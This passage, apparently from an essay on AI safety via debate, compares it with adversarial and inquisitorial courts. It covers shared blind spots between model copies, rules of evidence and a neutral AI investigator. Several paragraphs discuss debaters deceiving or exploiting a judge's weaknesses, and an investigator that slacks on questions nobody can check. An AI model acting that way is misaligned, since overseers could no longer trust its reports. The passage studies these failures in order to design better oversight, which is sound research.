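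A neutral investigator's mistakes are also less likely to be challenged. The neutral students in the Lind experiment passed on whatever mix of facts they had found, so an unrepresentative mix would have reached the judge unchanged. Damaska thinks that non-adversarial systems probably give the court somewhat more information, but that this information may be less reliable.

An AI system that investigated a question alone could fixate in the same way, forming a theory after the first few documents and then searching for others that fit it. Unlike a court, which cannot copy its judge, a developer could reduce this risk by giving several copies of the system the documents in different orders and comparing their conclusions.

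### Redesigning online reports

Wang and colleagues propose the opposite change for online reporting systems, from an inquisitorial towards an adversarial form. They studied Discord, a chat platform whose communities mostly rely on volunteer moderators. When a user reports harassment in a private conversation, a moderator gathers the evidence, decides whom to contact and rules on the report. The reported user seldom takes part.

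The researchers interviewed five moderators and seven users, and also drew on earlier studies. Users who report harassment must either hand over more of a private conversation or risk losing for lack of evidence. They often learn little about what evidence the moderator used. A moderator may also be a friend of someone involved, or a party to the conflict.

The proposed design lets users decide which messages to disclose and helps them prove that the messages are genuine. Users can abuse both parts by leaving out messages that change the meaning of the rest, or by faking a screenshot with someone else's name and picture. Courts deter such conduct with severe penalties, but a user banned from a platform can open a new account. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on technical checks. For example, an improved forwarding function would let the platform confirm that a message was real, and automated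 tools would record how the user obtained it. They also propose a way to report messages that disappear after a short time.

Debate experiments use a similar safeguard when software verifies the debaters' quotations. In both settings, the safeguard prevents invented evidence but does not stop anyone from choosing genuine evidence that misleads. Debate relies on the opponent, who has read the same text, to point out misleading choices. The accused user has usually seen the same conversation and could do this too, but only if the procedure lets them respond.

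The study offers no evidence that adversarial reporting leads to more accurate rulings. Wang and colleagues want to give users more privacy and a fairer process, and they note that earlier work associates the inquisitorial model more closely with finding the truth. They also describe more fully adversarial processes. Wikipedia lets editors argue out disputes before the community, and eBay once had buyers and sellers submit evidence in turn to a jury of other users. Critics say these processes take a lot of work and tend to end in stalemate.

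### What a developer can change

Michael and colleagues argue that some objections to adversarial courts are much weaker when applied to AI debate. Using the same model on both sides could remove differences in skill and access to information, and running a long debate automatically is much easier than holding a long trial. Developers could also address other objections, though none disappears completely.

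| Problem in court | What a developer could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal skill | Use copies of the same model | One side may have the harder argument to make |
| Unequal resources | Give both sides the same tools, documents and computation | Refuting a claim may take more computation than making it |
| Surprise | Share all the evidence in advance and allow nothing new in the last turn | A new argument about old evidence may come too late for a reply |
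| Cost | Run the debates automatically | A person still has to judge them, or check the model that does |
| Distorted testimony | Use fixed documents and verify quotations | Debaters can still choose misleading passages |

Damaska's concern about witnesses mostly doesn't apply when the evidence is a text, because questioning a text doesn't alter it. It would apply if debaters could interview people or query other AI models. A debater could then ask leading questions until it received a useful answer and quote only that answer, so the judge would need to see the whole exchange.

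Developers can also repeat a debate with the sides exchanged, which a court cannot do because the lawyers would remember the first trial. If the same answer wins both times, a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the result. If the same debater wins both times, the verdicts are weak evidence about which answer is correct. But repeating the debate doubles the judge's work, and it does not help if both debaters miss the same thing.

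### Where two copies are weakest

Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. Suppose a model always misreads a statistical table in the same way. If one copy relies on this misreading in a debate, the other will probably not object, because it also reads the table as supporting the claim. The zero-sum reward gives the opponent a reason to point out the mistake, but does not enable it to notice the mistake.

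A debater that lies about what the table shows must have read it correctly, so a copy of the same model can probably read it correctly too. Debate between copies should therefore be better at exposing deliberate deception than sincere mistakes. It may still expose some mistakes, because a debater with an assigned side has to look for problems that the model would not have looked for on its own.

Suppose two different models each overlook the decisive flaw in 20% of arguments. Both will miss it in 4% of arguments if their failures are independent, and in 20% if they always fail together, as two copies of the same model might. Different models' failures would rarely be fully independent, since developers train them on much of the same text, so the real figure would probably lie between 4% and 20%.

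Using different models brings back the gap in skill, which swayed the AI judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiment. A developer could use copies of one model for most debates and replace one copy with a different model in a sample of them. If the different model regularly found flaws that the copy had missed, this would reveal a blind spot that the copies share. The developer would still need a way to confirm that the flaws were real.

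### Borrowing rules of evidence

Another proposal is to give debates rules like those that control what a jury may hear. The US Federal Rules of Evidence generally admit relevant evidence unless another rule excludes it. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Rule 403 lets a court exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead the jury, confuse the issues, cause unfair prejudice or waste time substantially outweighs its value.

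Developers could apply similar rules by training debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or by having a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees them. A mediator would do some of the checking otherwise left to the opponent and the judge.

Simple rules would be the easiest to enforce. Software can reject an unverified quotation or new evidence in the last turn. A rule like 403 is much harder to apply, because the mediator has to assess how much an argument is worth and how likely it is to mislead. If the judge is too weak to work this out, the mediator has to be stronger than the judge and needs supervision itself. A mediator that wrongly removed the honest debater's best argument could decide the debate without anyone noticing.

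Exclusion rules can also keep out useful evidence. Damaska observes that the adversarial system's rules keep much relevant and valuable information from the jury, while continental courts filter evidence less finely. Some rules have nothing to do with accuracy. Lawyer-client privilege, for example, protects confidential advice even when revealing it would help the court, so debate has no obvious reason to copy it.

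The existing rules also reflect long experience with people. AI judges have different weaknesses, such as changing their verdict when the order of the arguments changes, so rules for them would have to come from tests. A developer could run debates on questions with known answers, with and without a proposed rule, and keep the rule only if it made the judge more accurate. For debates with human judges, one rule to test is a ban on the rhetorical tactics, such as jargon, that swayed verdicts in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

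### A neutral AI investigator

Inquisitorial courts suggest a more basic alternative, replacing the two debaters with one neutral AI investigator. Michael and colleagues objected that developers do not know how to give such a system a direct incentive to seek the truth.

Their objection is strongest for questions that nobody can check. But a developer could train an investigator on the many questions with answers that can be checked, such as questions about a long text, tasks to find bugs planted in a program, or predictions of events that will soon happen. The investigator would collect the evidence on each side and give a probability for each answer, and a proper scoring rule would reward accuracy. It would have no reason to favour either side or to stop after finding evidence for one.

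It is unclear whether an AI investigator trained against an answer key would investigate the same way when nobody could check its answers. During training, an investigator that seeks the truth earns almost the same reward as one that predicts the answer key. They behave differently only where the key is wrong or missing, which is where people would need the investigator most. The investigator might also learn to recognise questions whose answers nobody can check and put less effort into them.

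Debate relies on a similar step. Michael and colleagues propose training an AI judge on questions across many domains, then testing whether its judgements remain reliable on harder ones. A neutral investigator has to stay honest and thorough on questions that nobody can check, even though the developer has no answer key with which to keep rewarding those qualities. In debate, the judge's ability to recognise the better case has to carry over to those questions instead. The judge can still give a verdict on any question, so the debaters still have a reason to expose each other's mistakes.

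That continuing reward also carries a risk, because debaters earn it by convincing the judge. Further training on questions without known answers could teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A neutral investigator that received no further training would not face this pressure. The choice between debaters and a neutral investigator therefore depends partly on whether a developer can test the investigator's honesty more convincingly than the judge's resistance to manipulation.

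Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy is the closest existing comparison, although the consultant argued for its own answer instead of reporting both sides. On questions about a text hidden from the judges, they reached more accurate verdicts with open consultancy than with the corresponding form of debate, but they accepted the consultant's wrong answers about as often as its right ones.

German civil procedure suggests a way to combine the two. A neutral AI investigator could collect passages that support each answer. Two debaters with access to the same source could then add whatever the investigator left out and dispute what the passages meant. The debaters would have less evidence to find, and a judge could easily confirm an omission because the debater would quote the missing passage. Parrish et al. and Khan et al. both found that judges did at least as well with quotations alone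 as with quotations and arguments, so the debaters might do best to add quotations and argue very little.

A developer could compare this arrangement with ordinary debate on hidden-text questions, keeping the amount of computation and the length of what the judge reads the same in both. Some of the investigator's reports should contain deliberate omissions or a bias towards the wrong answer. The share of these flawed reports that the judge caught would measure what the debaters added, which overall accuracy could hide.
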